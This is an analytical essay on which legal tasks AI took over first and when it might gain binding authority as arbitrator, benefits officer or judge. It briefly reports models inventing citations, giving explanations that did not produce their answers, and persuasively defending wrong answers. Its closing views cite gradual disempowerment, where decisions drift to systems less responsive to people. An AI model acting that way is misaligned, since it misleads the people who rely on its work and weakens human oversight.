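A survey of large US firms found almost no growth in total billed hours between 2010 and the middle of the decade, while the number of US lawyers grew by 1 to 2 per cent a year. These figures end before language models arrived, so they aren't a test of the forecast, but they show that the market for lawyers was already weak for reasons unrelated to current AI.

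These totals don't isolate AI's effect. Isolating it would require comparing similar firms that adopted the tools at different times, or kinds of practice that differ in how much of their work software can do. *AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025) lists some legal occupations as potentially susceptible to AI, but that is a projection. Remus and Levy made a modest attempt to separate the causes. They found that document review was already only 6 per cent of hours at the largest firms in 2012, before predictive coding was in wide use, and concluded that clients had probably moved the work to cheaper contract lawyers before software could do it.

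We also can't tell from the number of lawyers whether software saved the 13 per cent. There were about 2 per cent more lawyers in 2025 than in 2017. If software had cut the time needed for a given amount of work by 13 per cent, and each lawyer still worked the same hours, the amount of legal work must have grown by about 17 per cent (1.02 divided by 0.87). Smaller time savings and less growth in work would fit the same headcount.

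### How a job grows while software takes over its tasks

Remus and Levy give the example of bank tellers, whose number per head of population rose for a time after cash machines were introduced, though people had expected it to fall. Each branch needed fewer tellers, so branches became cheaper to run, and banks competed by opening more of them.

Suppose a claim like the one over the bottling machine takes 100 hours of lawyers' time, 40 of them on document review. Software that cuts review time by 85 per cent reduces the total to 66 hours. If the lower cost leads clients to bring 50 per cent more claims, lawyers work 99 hours for every 100 they worked before, and a slightly larger increase would create jobs. There is room for such an increase, since by many estimates more than three quarters of Americans' civil legal needs go unmet.

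Lawsuits add another source of demand for lawyers' time, because each side's effort depends on the other's. If the buyer's lawyer spends the hours that software saved her on another expert report about the dock strike, the seller's lawyer has to answer it. Remus and Levy compare this to an arms race. They expect software to reduce lawyers' hours more reliably on work without an opponent, such as writing a will or setting up a company, where the effort needed is roughly fixed.

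The more time software saves, the more demand has to grow to keep the same lawyers busy. If software cut the work on a claim from 100 hours to 10, clients would have to bring ten times as many claims.

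## The order in which legal tasks were automated

The 2017 forecast left out the work of deciding cases, so it could not show whether that work is automated last. The eight cases can show this, and their dates fit poorly with the claim that retrieval is automated first. Parole boards relied on risk scores decades before lawyers relied on software to review documents, and a Michigan agency let a program issue binding decisions ten years before two New York lawyers filed research produced by ChatGPT.

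### Dates for the eight cases

| Case | Capability | Reliance | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review with predictive coding | 2009 | 2012 | Not yet |
| Document review by generative AI | 2026 | 2026 | Not yet |
| Contract analysis | 2024 | Not yet | Not yet |
| Legal research and drafting | 2025 | 2023 | Not yet |
| Risk scores | 1954 | Early 1970s | Not yet |
| Government decisions without a human | Not yet | 2013 | 2013 |
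| Language models compared with judges | 2025 | Not yet | Not yet |
| AI-drafted awards and judgments | Not yet | 2025 | Not yet |

"Not yet" means that no public evidence showed a crossing by early December 2026. In three of the eight cases, people relied on a machine before any test had shown that it could do the work. Several entries are matters of interpretation:

- The 2012 date for predictive coding is the first court approval. Surden (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, wrote that lawyers still made the final decision on relevance, which suggests a later date. But they made it only for documents the software had not already filtered out, so they were relying on it for the rest.
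- The 1954 date for risk scores is Meehl's review of studies that compared formulas with experts. Anyone who wants a test against bail judges would choose 2018. Anyone who counts lending could enter 2023 under authority, when the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be a decision.
- Government software could do tax arithmetic long before 2013. "Not yet" refers to the harder finding MiDAS made, that a claimant had committed fraud.
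- Lawyers may already rely on contract software, but their signatures don't show how much they read.
- The 2025 date for models compared with judges covers following the law on agreed facts, not weighing it against fairness.
- AI-drafted rulings bound people in 2025, but only because a human had issued them.

### Four explanations

The retrieval-first claim is one of four explanations for the order in which machines take over legal work. Another is that machines take over structured work first. Remus and Levy call a task structured if a set of instructions can model it, whether programmers write the instructions or software estimates them from data. Surden similarly wrote in 2019 that AI does well where there are patterns, rules and definite right answers, and badly with abstract ideas such as "reasonableness".

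A third explanation is that machines first take over work that is easy to check. Its best source is *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, in which Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan divide legal AI into three types:

- Information processing, such as sorting requests for legal help by area of law.
- Tasks that need creativity, reasoning or judgment, such as preparing a court filing.
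- Predictions about the future, such as whether a defendant will reoffend.

Kapoor and his colleagues ask whether a task has a clear correct answer and whether the machine can observe the information that matters. Sorting requests usually passes both tests. A filing has no single correct answer, because good lawyers choose different strategies. A prediction about a defendant fails the second test, because no file records his intentions or whether he will seek help. The researchers rank tasks by how hard they are to evaluate and do not offer a timetable, but their online summary, *Will AI transform law?*, adds that the most transformative uses are also harder for AI, which implies that those uses will be automated later.

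The last explanation is that people first hand over work where mistakes do little harm and carry little liability. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) links this to verification. In its model, the cost of verifying an AI's work includes the time during which someone is liable for an undetected error. A programmer learns of some errors in milliseconds, but a company that buys a machine may not learn that the contract's liability cap is too low until the machine catches fire years later.

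### Counting pairs

These explanations can be compared on five tasks: legal research, document review, drafting, scoring a defendant's risk, and deciding a case. A rank of 1 means that the explanation predicts the task will be automated first, and equal ranks mean that it predicts no order between the tasks.

| Task | Retrieval first | Structured first | Easily checked first | Cheap errors first |
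|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Document review | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Drafting | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Risk scoring | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Deciding a case | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Risk scoring ranks fourth in the retrieval-first ordering because it is used in bail and parole decisions, which are discretionary. It ranks first for structure because a risk score is a sum of points for recorded facts. Errors in research and drafting rank as the least harmful because a lawyer can correct them before the work leaves her office.

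The test takes every pair of tasks and asks whether they crossed a threshold in the predicted order:

score = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Kendall's tau compares the predicted and actual order of each pair of tasks, and five tasks make ten pairs. A perfect prediction scores +1 and an exactly reversed one scores −1. Pairs with the same date or the same rank count toward the total number of pairs, but not as correct or incorrect.

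These are the dates to compare:

- Capability: risk scoring in 1954, document review in 2009, and the other three in 2025.
- Reliance: risk scoring in the early 1970s, document review in 2012, deciding a case in 2013, and research and drafting in 2023.
- Authority: deciding a case in 2013, and the other four not yet.

The dates for "deciding a case" come from two very different programs. The capability date comes from GPT-5's rulings in the car-accident experiment, and the other two dates come from MiDAS.

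At the reliance threshold, the retrieval-first claim scores (3 − 6) / 10 = −0.3. Three of the ten task pairs agree with it: document review came before drafting and deciding, and risk scoring came before deciding. Six disagree: research came after document review, risk scoring and deciding; drafting came after risk scoring and deciding; and document review came after risk scoring. Research and drafting tie.

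At the capability threshold, three pairs agree, four disagree and three tie, which gives −0.1. At the authority threshold, the task that should have come last came first, so four pairs disagree, six tie, and the score is −0.4. The same count for the other explanations gives:

| Explanation | Capability | Reliance | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval first | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Structured first | +0.7 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
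| Easily checked first | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Cheap errors first | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

The authority column provides very little evidence. Institutions don't normally make memos or search results binding, so only risk scores and decisions could realistically become binding, and a single pair of tasks isn't enough for a test.

The other two columns support only rough conclusions. With five tasks and no tied dates, a random ranking would score +0.6 or more about 12 per cent of the time. The ties at the capability threshold limit the score to +0.7, which a random ranking reaches one time in 20. If the four explanations are independent, the chance that at least one reaches +0.7 by luck is about 19 per cent. Anyone who ranks the tasks today also already knows the dates, and can easily favour an explanation without meaning to.

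Changing one date can also change the result. If risk scores reached capability in 2018 instead of 1954, the structured-first score falls from +0.7 to +0.5 and the retrieval-first score rises from −0.1 to +0.1. The evidence is therefore good enough to say that the retrieval-first claim fits poorly, but not that structure is the right explanation.

### Rules before standards, for one generation of models

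Another weakness of the structure explanation is that a task may not look structured until a machine has done it. The car-accident experiment avoids this problem because Klerman and Spamann wrote one version with a clear rule (Wyoming) and one with an open-ended standard (South Dakota) before any language model took part.

Posner and Saran found that two of the models, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro, departed from the law more often under the standard than under the rule, as the judges did. This is what the explanation predicts. But Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 followed both the rule and the standard every time, and the older GPT-4.1 followed only the standard. The gap between rules and standards therefore existed for some models but had closed by the next version of Gemini, so a forecaster who had correctly predicted the order would have had very little time to use the prediction.

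### Why risk scores came so early

The capability threshold is easy to reach if qualified people are bad at the task. Kapoor and colleagues report that COMPAS, the sentencing score in the *Loomis* case, was right only about 65 per cent of the time, and that people with no background in criminal justice predicted about as well. They also describe how a score can fail when it is used in a new place. In Cook County, Illinois, the rate of violent reoffending was a tenth of the rate in the national data behind the Public Safety Assessment. The early adoption of risk scores is therefore not evidence that the scores were good.

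Risk scoring also shows that "easy to check" has two meanings. Kapoor and his co-authors rank prediction as the hardest type of task to evaluate because the model lacks some of the relevant information. But a court that releases a defendant learns within months whether he came back, whereas a lawyer may never learn which documents a review missed. Risk scoring should rank first if tasks are ordered by how soon the outcome is known. Ranking it first raises the easily-checked-first score from −0.2 to +0.6 for capability and from −0.3 to +0.5 for reliance. The criteria Kapoor and his co-authors use are more useful for their original purpose, identifying the claims about legal AI that deserve the most suspicion.

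### Drafting before dependable citation

The pair count leaves out the best-known exception to the retrieval-first order, which is that AI could help with drafting before it was reliable for research. In 2023, GPT-4 could already help students write a complaint or a contract faster and slightly better, but it still invented cases. Research and drafting tie at every threshold in the count because the tests in which AI products matched or beat lawyers came a month apart in 2025.

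It is easy to check whether a case exists by consulting a list of cases, but a model without such a list could not do this. Law professors who had processed briefs by computer reported in The Conversation's *Robots are coming for the lawyers* that it can be hard to predict which tasks are easy to automate, and gave the citations in a brief as an example.

Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan had doubts about AI for legal reasoning but made one exception, for spotting errors in documents. The US Social Security Administration uses a simple model that flags a draft decision if it denies benefits without addressing one of the applicant's medical claims. Whether a draft contains this error is a yes-or-no question, and the file contains everything the program needs to answer it. The model handles one type of error in one type of document. General models given a similar job on contracts in 2026 still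 missed many of the errors, even though their answers were easy to check.

Checking probably matters more for how much work is left to people. In *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), the human effort on a hard-to-check job is roughly (ν + c)E, where E is the size of the job, ν is the share of it that is new, and c is the effort of checking each unit of work. Suppose a brief takes 100 hours, a fifth of the work is new, and checking takes 0.3 hours for each hour of work. A person still spends 50 hours on it. If software could do all the checking, that would fall to 20 hours, because a lawyer who knows that an argument fails still has to find one that would succeed.

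### Expensive errors for someone else

The idea that people hand over low-stakes work first has the worst score at the reliance threshold, −0.5. Before most lawyers knew about chatbots, governments had used MiDAS to accuse people of fraud and Robodebt to claim debts that people often did not owe.

These errors were very expensive, but at first the people accused paid for them. Michigan settled with its claimants about seven years after it stopped making findings by computer alone, while a lawyer who files an invented case may be fined within months. If the tasks are ranked by how much a mistake costs the institution using the machine, from least to most, risk scoring and deciding tie for first, document review comes next, and research and drafting tie for last. The reliance score then rises from −0.5 to +0.6. This ranking was based on the dates, so the score does not test it. The explanation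 is still plausible, and it could be tested on benefits offices, insurers and hospitals, where some institutions bear the cost of their mistakes and others don't.

### Cheap prediction and the value of judgment

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have a different account of why people keep the final step. A decision combines a prediction with a judgment about how much each outcome matters. Digitopoly's *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016) argues that the two are complements, like cars and petrol, so cheaper predictions increase the demand for judgment. Their book *Prediction Machines* (2018) gives the example of a rain forecast, which is no use to someone who doesn't know how much she minds getting wet or carrying an umbrella.

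In the bottling-machine dispute, software might estimate a 60 per cent chance that the buyer wins the $40,000. The buyer would still have to decide whether to accept $20,000, based on how much it dislikes risk and wants to keep its supplier. If such forecasts cost almost nothing, the buyer might request one for every late delivery and face many more of these choices. On this account, judgment stays with people because it becomes more valuable, not because machines learn it last.

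Their later work qualifies this. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, separate two kinds of judgment. Opportunity judgment is the ability to notice that something could be improved. If a worker spots another improvement with probability γ each time, and each one is worth M after costs, the whole process is worth

V = γM / (1 − γ).

A better tool always makes opportunity judgment more valuable. Suppose a drafting tool raises M from $1,000 to $2,000. V then rises from $1,000 to $2,000 for a lawyer with γ = 0.5 and from $9,000 to $18,000 for one with γ = 0.9, so the better lawyer gains nine times as much.

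Payoff judgment, the ability to choose the right action once the situation is known, may lose value. The paper's example is a doctor who must choose a treatment after making a diagnosis. A diagnostic tool leads her to put less effort into the diagnosis, and if she cuts back so far that results get worse, her skill at choosing treatments loses value. An arbitrator who stops reading files because the software's drafts are good is in a similar position.

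The legal evidence supports the distinction between noticing an opportunity and acting on it. In the contract negotiation tests, models did much worse when they had to decide for themselves which clauses to change than after lawyers had marked the disputed points.

The evidence supports two of their other claims less well. *Prediction Machines* states that only humans provide judgment, but the 2025 paper accepts that generative AI provides some of both kinds of judgment. The 2025 paper also argues that better tools may make full automation less likely, because automating a decision means fixing the judgment in advance. Government decisions fit this argument, since simple programs have authority to make them and language models do not, although legal rules may explain the difference. Document review does not fit, because LinkedIn has used a language model to make final decisions.

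### The objection that none of this was judgment

A defender of the retrieval-first claim can reply that no machine in these cases exercised judgment, because MiDAS applied a crude rule and GPT-5 followed precedents that the researchers had chosen to point to one answer. This is a serious objection. If it is accepted and deciding a case is marked "not yet" at all three thresholds, the claim scores +0.1 for capability, +0.1 for reliance and 0 for authority. It no longer does worse than chance, but it hardly does better. Four pairs of tasks still contradict it, because risk scoring came before research, document review and drafting, and document review came before research.

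The defender could also remove risk scores, since they only predict. That leaves four tasks and six pairs, of which four agree and one disagrees, and the score rises to +0.5 for both capability and reliance. But this removes every program that took part in a decision, so deciding comes last whatever the dates are.

The same strictness should apply to the tasks automated first. Good lawyers could disagree about some of the documents in the TREC experiment. If sorting such documents counts as judgment, machines matched people at a form of judgment in 2009, sixteen years before they matched them at legal research. If it doesn't count because a senior lawyer had set the standard, it is hard to see why a judge's application of the South Dakota standard should count.

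The objection is strongest for discretion, where the law permits several outcomes. Officials had already chosen among those outcomes when they wrote the parole guidelines and bail grids. No machine in the eight cases openly chose among lawful outcomes and bound someone to the result.

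## What the legal record implies for when AI takes over institutional decisions

To forecast when AI will take over a decision role, you need three estimates: when models can do the work, how long people then take to rely on them, and how long an institution takes to make the output binding. Most public forecasts of AI cover only the first. In the legal cases, the last stage took longest, and its length depended on where the role gets its authority.

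An arbitrator's power comes from a contract, so two parties can give it to a machine if a court will enforce the machine's decision. A benefits officer's power comes from a statute, which a legislature can amend. A trial judge's power usually comes from a constitution. The US Constitution gives the judicial power to courts whose judges serve "during good Behaviour", and Germany's Basic Law entrusts it to judges. The estimates here cover one part of each job: for the arbitrator, a small claim decided on documents; for the benefits officer, a finding that someone committed benefit fraud; and for the judge, a civil trial with witnesses.

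### What METR's task lengths measure

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times skilled contractors on each task, then fits a curve that relates a model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts 50 per cent success. It measures how hard the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them much faster than a person.

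*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every assumption tried. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at this rate of growth that is only about four months of progress.

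Few arbitrators spend 27 hours on an $18,000 claim, so by task length alone a model could already do the job. But METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a program can score. Models performed substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole. METR also compares models with people who are new to the project, and it expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

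Models improve fastest where software can check the answer, because developers can then train them on millions of scored attempts. The research group Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics and may not extend to work that is harder to verify. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's harder-to-score tests. Models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful. On the design task, though, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Weighing arguments is much closer to a judge's work than fixing code is, so these results are a better guide to law than the 27-hour time horizon.

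### From benchmarks to ordinary work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents perform on the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46 per cent of tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in one area. Naam's (2026) figures for the same company's results, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, imply that the agents reached 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 12 minutes. Raising the required success rate from about half to 80 per cent therefore shortened the feasible task roughly fifteenfold, and arbitration would require a higher rate still.

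Naam's benchmark extrapolations were 33 to 133 times longer than OpenAI's real horizon, depending on the models and dates compared. He discusses several objections, including that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and that some tasks may be impossible. But Epoch AI also found a gap when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the organisation's daily work. None met its standard for an employee.

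A gap this large delays a forecast less than one might expect. If the horizon for legal work is k times shorter than for METR's tasks, and both double every d months, law lags behind software by

delay = d × log₂(k).

With d = 3.6, a tenfold gap means a delay of one year and a hundredfold gap a delay of two. The delay is longer if law also improves more slowly, as Naam thinks real work does. The table uses METR's 27 hours and guesses how long a person would need for each kind of case:

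| Case | Human time | Law level with software | Law's horizon 100 times shorter | 100 times shorter, doubling half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small claim on documents | 4 hours | Already | Early 2028 | Early 2029 |
| Finding of benefit fraud | 8 hours | Already | Spring 2028 | Autumn 2029 |
| Civil trial | 40 hours | Early 2027 | Early 2029 | Early 2031 |

These dates are for 50 per cent success, which is too low for any of the three roles. They are probably too early for the judge, who also has to run a hearing and decide which witnesses to believe. Nobody has built a controlled test of either task. The dates may be too late for the arbitrator, since GPT-5 already followed the law every time in the car-accident experiment, where it was given the facts and precedents.

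On legal benchmarks, models still often fail at longer work. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) gave 13 models web search, a database of court opinions and up to three hours per question. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* reports that the share of answers meeting every requirement rose from 48 per cent in July 2026 to 55 per cent in October. On another benchmark, LegalReasonBench, no model met every criterion on any matter.

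It is not clear that lawyers would do better than AI agents. *Parthenon Law* (2026), a study of agents on the 1,251 matters in a Harvey benchmark, notes that nobody has run a controlled test of lawyers on them. It therefore compares the agents with a perfect score, which few lawyers would reach. Graders of legal work also disagree. In *Legal Research Bench*, human graders agreed with one another 83.4 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.4 had an agreement rate of 87.4 per cent. If a model can grade legal research as consistently as lawyers can, developers can train models on legal work much as they train them on code, and the gap between law and software should narrow.

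### Superhuman AI before 2028

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects all of this much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Until November 2026, the most bullish of them gave even odds that AI would replace the best researchers before 2029.

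In their forecast, automated researchers would speed up AI research, and the faster research would produce models that are good at everything else, so skill at software doesn't need to carry over to law directly. The main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 per cent.

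A surprise that big is a good reason either to change the forecast or to doubt the measurement, and outsiders can't easily tell which. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. The forecasters also tried other methods, and most of their central dates for automated researchers fall between February 2027 and mid-2028.

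Based on these sources, reasonable ranges for when a model first matches qualified people in a controlled test are 2026 to 2029 for the small arbitration, 2027 to 2031 for the fraud finding, and 2028 to 2034 for the trial. The early dates are close to the AI Futures view. The late dates allow for slower progress on work that software can't check and for the time needed to build a convincing test.

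### From capability to reliance

The lag between a published test of a tool and its use in law has varied widely. Grossman and Cormack published their evidence for predictive coding in 2011, two years after the experiment, and a court approved its use a year later, in February 2012. Generative AI took two years, from researchers' first test on a live document review in 2024 to June 2026, when a judge let LinkedIn use it to make the final decisions on responsiveness. The other side had not objected to the tool itself. Risk scores took nearly twenty years, from Meehl's review in 1954 to the parole guidelines of the early 1970s. The lag can also be negative, since lawyers filed research from ChatGPT about two years before AI products beat lawyers in a research test.

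Chatbots probably spread faster because nobody had to adopt them officially. The parole board had to write guidelines, but a judge can open a chatbot in a browser and ask for a draft ruling. The University of Chicago Law School reports that surveys suggest most federal judges already use AI tools, though this includes uses unrelated to deciding cases.

The recent cases suggest a lag of zero to three years before people in at least one institution routinely accept a capable model's decisions. The lag for a whole profession could easily be ten years or more. Ten years after courts approved predictive coding, most lawyers in the American Bar Association's survey had never come across it.

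### From reliance to authority

Software's output became binding either almost immediately or after several decades. Michigan's unemployment agency already had the power to make fraud findings, so its MiDAS software could issue them from the first day. German offices began automating routine decisions in the 1960s, but a federal law on fully automated decisions followed only in 2017. American parole and bail scores have influenced decisions for about fifty years without replacing the person who decides.

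An arbitrator's signature already makes an AI-drafted award enforceable, so institutions have less reason to remove the arbitrator. Removing her saves only the time she still spends on each case, which shrinks as she reads less carefully. Institutions therefore gain the most from full automation where cases are numerous and each is worth little, which is why online marketplaces automated small refunds long ago. There is less pressure to automate a week-long trial.

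### Approvals that carry over to new tools

A tool that does the same job as an approved one can be accepted with much less argument. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, for example, the company could use generative AI under the existing rules for technology-assisted review without first proving its accuracy. Even so, generative AI took about a year longer than the older technology to go from first published test to acceptance, although two cases are too few to show a trend.

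The same thing could happen in government. The German tax code and Britain's 2025 data law permit automated decisions without specifying the technology, so an agency could replace a simple program with a language model without asking the legislature again. In arbitration, the human signature likewise allows the technology behind a decision to change without new approval. No existing approval covers a trial judge's role, and letting lawyers use software to sort documents does not authorize software to decide the case.

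Letting a new tool inherit an older tool's approval is also risky, because the evidence for that approval concerns the older tool, and the new one may fail in ways that nobody tested. Language models, for example, can write persuasive explanations for wrong answers, which predictive coding could not do.

### Dates for three roles

Adding the three estimates gives a range for each role. The target is a machine that can do the work as well as qualified people and whose output binds the parties without a human making the decision.

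| Role | Capability | Lag to reliance | Lag to authority | Binding decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrator, small claim on documents | 2026–2029 | 0–1 years | 1–6 years | 2027–2036 |
| Benefits officer, finding of fraud | 2027–2031 | 0–2 years | 0–10 years | 2027–2043 |
| Trial judge, civil case with witnesses | 2028–2034 | 0–3 years | 15 years or more | 2043 or later, possibly never |

AI could gain the authority to arbitrate soon after it becomes capable of it, because willing parties could already sign a clause appointing an AI arbitrator and look for a court that will enforce the award. It could also take years, especially in countries like France, where only a natural person may arbitrate. The Quebec annulment is weaker evidence of resistance, because the parties there had not agreed to let an AI decide their case.

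The range is widest for the benefits officer because one agency may start using a program under an existing statute, as Michigan did, while another waits for a new statute. Australia was still consulting on a legal framework eighteen months after the Robodebt inquiry recommended one. The sum also assumes that agencies wait until a machine is capable, but the agencies that used Robodebt and MiDAS did not.

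The 15-year figure for the judge is little more than a guess at how fast a country could change its constitution if machines were clearly better and most voters wanted them. The right to a fair hearing, which Justice Opperman invoked in *FJL v TGO*, would be another obstacle. A government could avoid some of these obstacles by moving small disputes from the courts to an agency, and the benefits officer's dates would then be the better guide.

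Authority is the largest source of uncertainty in every row. It accounts for five of the nine years in the arbitrator's range and ten of the sixteen in the benefits officer's. If the AI Futures Project is right and models can do all three jobs by the end of 2027, the latest date falls from 2036 to 2034 for the arbitrator and from 2043 to 2039 for the benefits officer. The earliest date for the judge moves by one year. A forecaster who wants to know when a machine will openly hold one of these offices should spend more time on arbitration law and benefits statutes than on METR's chart.

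The chart matters much more for reliance. The same table puts routine reliance at 2026–2030 for the arbitrator, 2027–2033 for the benefits officer and 2028–2037 for the judge. On these numbers, judges could spend a decade or longer approving what are in effect a model's decisions before any country lets the model issue them.

### Five views on timing

Lifland and colleagues' figure of 35 to 65 per cent is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, not of what institutions will let it do. Anyone who expects AI to take over institutional decisions quickly must also assume that superhuman AI would overcome legal and political resistance, perhaps because countries that use it outcompete those that don't. That is possible, but the legal record provides no test of it, because no court or agency has yet had a system much better than its own staff.

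Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, by contrast, expect AI's large economic effects to take decades, as electricity's did, and adoption to be slowest where errors are dangerous. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates advances in AI methods from the products built on them and from the slower process by which organisations change to use those products. The slow spread of predictive coding supports their view, but MiDAS and Robodebt do not, so their argument works best for institutions that suffer the consequences of their own errors.

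Eric Posner thinks AI is unlikely to replace judges soon, according to the University of Chicago Law School's account of his April 2026 lecture. He argues that a model can't reliably explain its decisions, because the reasons it gives may not be what produced the answer. Judges also belong to a hierarchy of courts that responds to politics and society, which would be hard to reproduce. And models learn from published opinions, which give the "official story" of a decision and often leave out what influenced the judge.

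The first and third objections are weaker than they look, since on Posner's own account human judges also give reasons that are not their motives. The objection about institutions is stronger, and better models would not remove it. Posner makes a similar point about close cases, where he wants a person to "flip the coin" so that others can dispute the result. He expects judges to use AI quietly and thinks private arbitration may adopt it first, which is consistent with the order of the dates above.

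Benjamin Alarie, a law professor in Toronto who co-founded the tax software company Blue J, is more hopeful. In *Can AI Make Justice More Just?*, Tews (2026) interviews him about how AI could speed up lawyers' work and make the legal system more accessible. *The Legal Singularity* (2023), by Alarie and Abdi Aidid, argues that better prediction will let people know in advance how the law applies to them. If so, fewer people would need a judge, and judges would have a smaller role without being replaced. That seems plausible in tax, where the facts are usually on paper, but less so in business disputes, which were among the hardest cases for the model of US civil litigation to predict. Alarie's company benefits if people believe that the law is predictable.

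*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and others, argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need people to work for them, and that people lose this source of influence as AI takes over the work. In this account, nobody has to seize power. Officials keep their titles while the real decisions move to systems that respond less and less to human interests.

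Law offers some evidence for a small version of this process. In the SCHUFA case, for example, bank clerks formally made decisions that a score had largely settled. Courts are better protected than most institutions, because the losing side has a reason to look for mistakes and can appeal. But that protection would do little to catch an arbitrator who accepted every AI draft, as long as the citations were real. The judge's forecast has a long gap between relying on AI and giving it formal authority. "Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al.) describes this situation, and a forecast that dates only the formal handover would miss it.

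### Lending, hiring, regulation and company boards

Subject to data protection and similar laws, a bank can let software refuse loans without anyone's permission, and it learns within a few years whether the people it accepted repaid. Automation has therefore gone further in lending, as in the SCHUFA case, than in law, and dates based on the legal record are too late for lending.

Employers also control their own hiring, but they get worse feedback on their decisions. An employer sees how the people it hired perform, but not how those it rejected would have performed. Researchers had the same problem with jailed defendants. Rejected applicants seldom find out why they failed, and few have lawyers. Like Michigan, employers could easily come to rely on software before anyone has shown that it makes good decisions. Discrimination law and the EU's AI Act, which classes recruitment tools as high-risk,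 may slow this.

A regulator that grants licences or approves products has statutory power, as a benefits officer does, but the companies it refuses can afford to sue. Software errors would therefore come to light sooner than they did in Robodebt. Regulators also choose how strict to be, and German law bars full automation of decisions that involve this kind of discretion unless another law allows it. AI will probably take over regulators' decisions in the later part of the range forecast for benefits officers.

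The law requires human directors on company boards, much as it requires human judges, but board decisions receive limited outside review, like those of arbitrators. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person, and British companies need at least one director who is. A director can still read an AI's recommendation and vote for it without telling anyone, no opposing party is present to challenge it, and courts usually defer to directors' informed decisions. Boards could therefore come to rely on AI sooner than courts do, while people keep formal authority for a long time.

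### Signs that would change the dates

Some of these would bring the dates forward:

- A court enforces an arbitration award that no human reviewed, or a country changes its arbitration law to allow one. The arbitrator's range would then shrink to the next few years.
- The American Arbitration Association publishes evidence that arbitrators who never see the AI's drafts usually reach the same results.
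- Models match experienced officials on closed fraud files under blind grading, including files where the claimant made an honest mistake.
- Britain's ministers define "meaningful human involvement" loosely, or Germany drops its exclusion of discretionary decisions, as Bavaria has.
- A court system lets a model decide small claims by default and offers a human judge only on request. This would be the clearest sign that the estimate for trial judges is too late.

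Other developments would push the forecast dates back. Courts elsewhere might adopt the Indian rule that one invented precedent voids a decision, which would make any AI draft risky to sign. Another scandal on the scale of Robodebt could lead legislatures to require a human decision in more cases. And if AI progress on METR's hard-to-score tasks stalls while time horizons on its software tasks keep doubling, the hundredfold gap assumed between software and law would be too small.

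Detecting reliance on AI in courts may not require a new law or experiment. Many courts record how long a case waits for a ruling, and these records could be as useful as time records in arbitration. If the wait falls sharply while the files stay the same length, the people signing the rulings may be leaving the decisions to AI.
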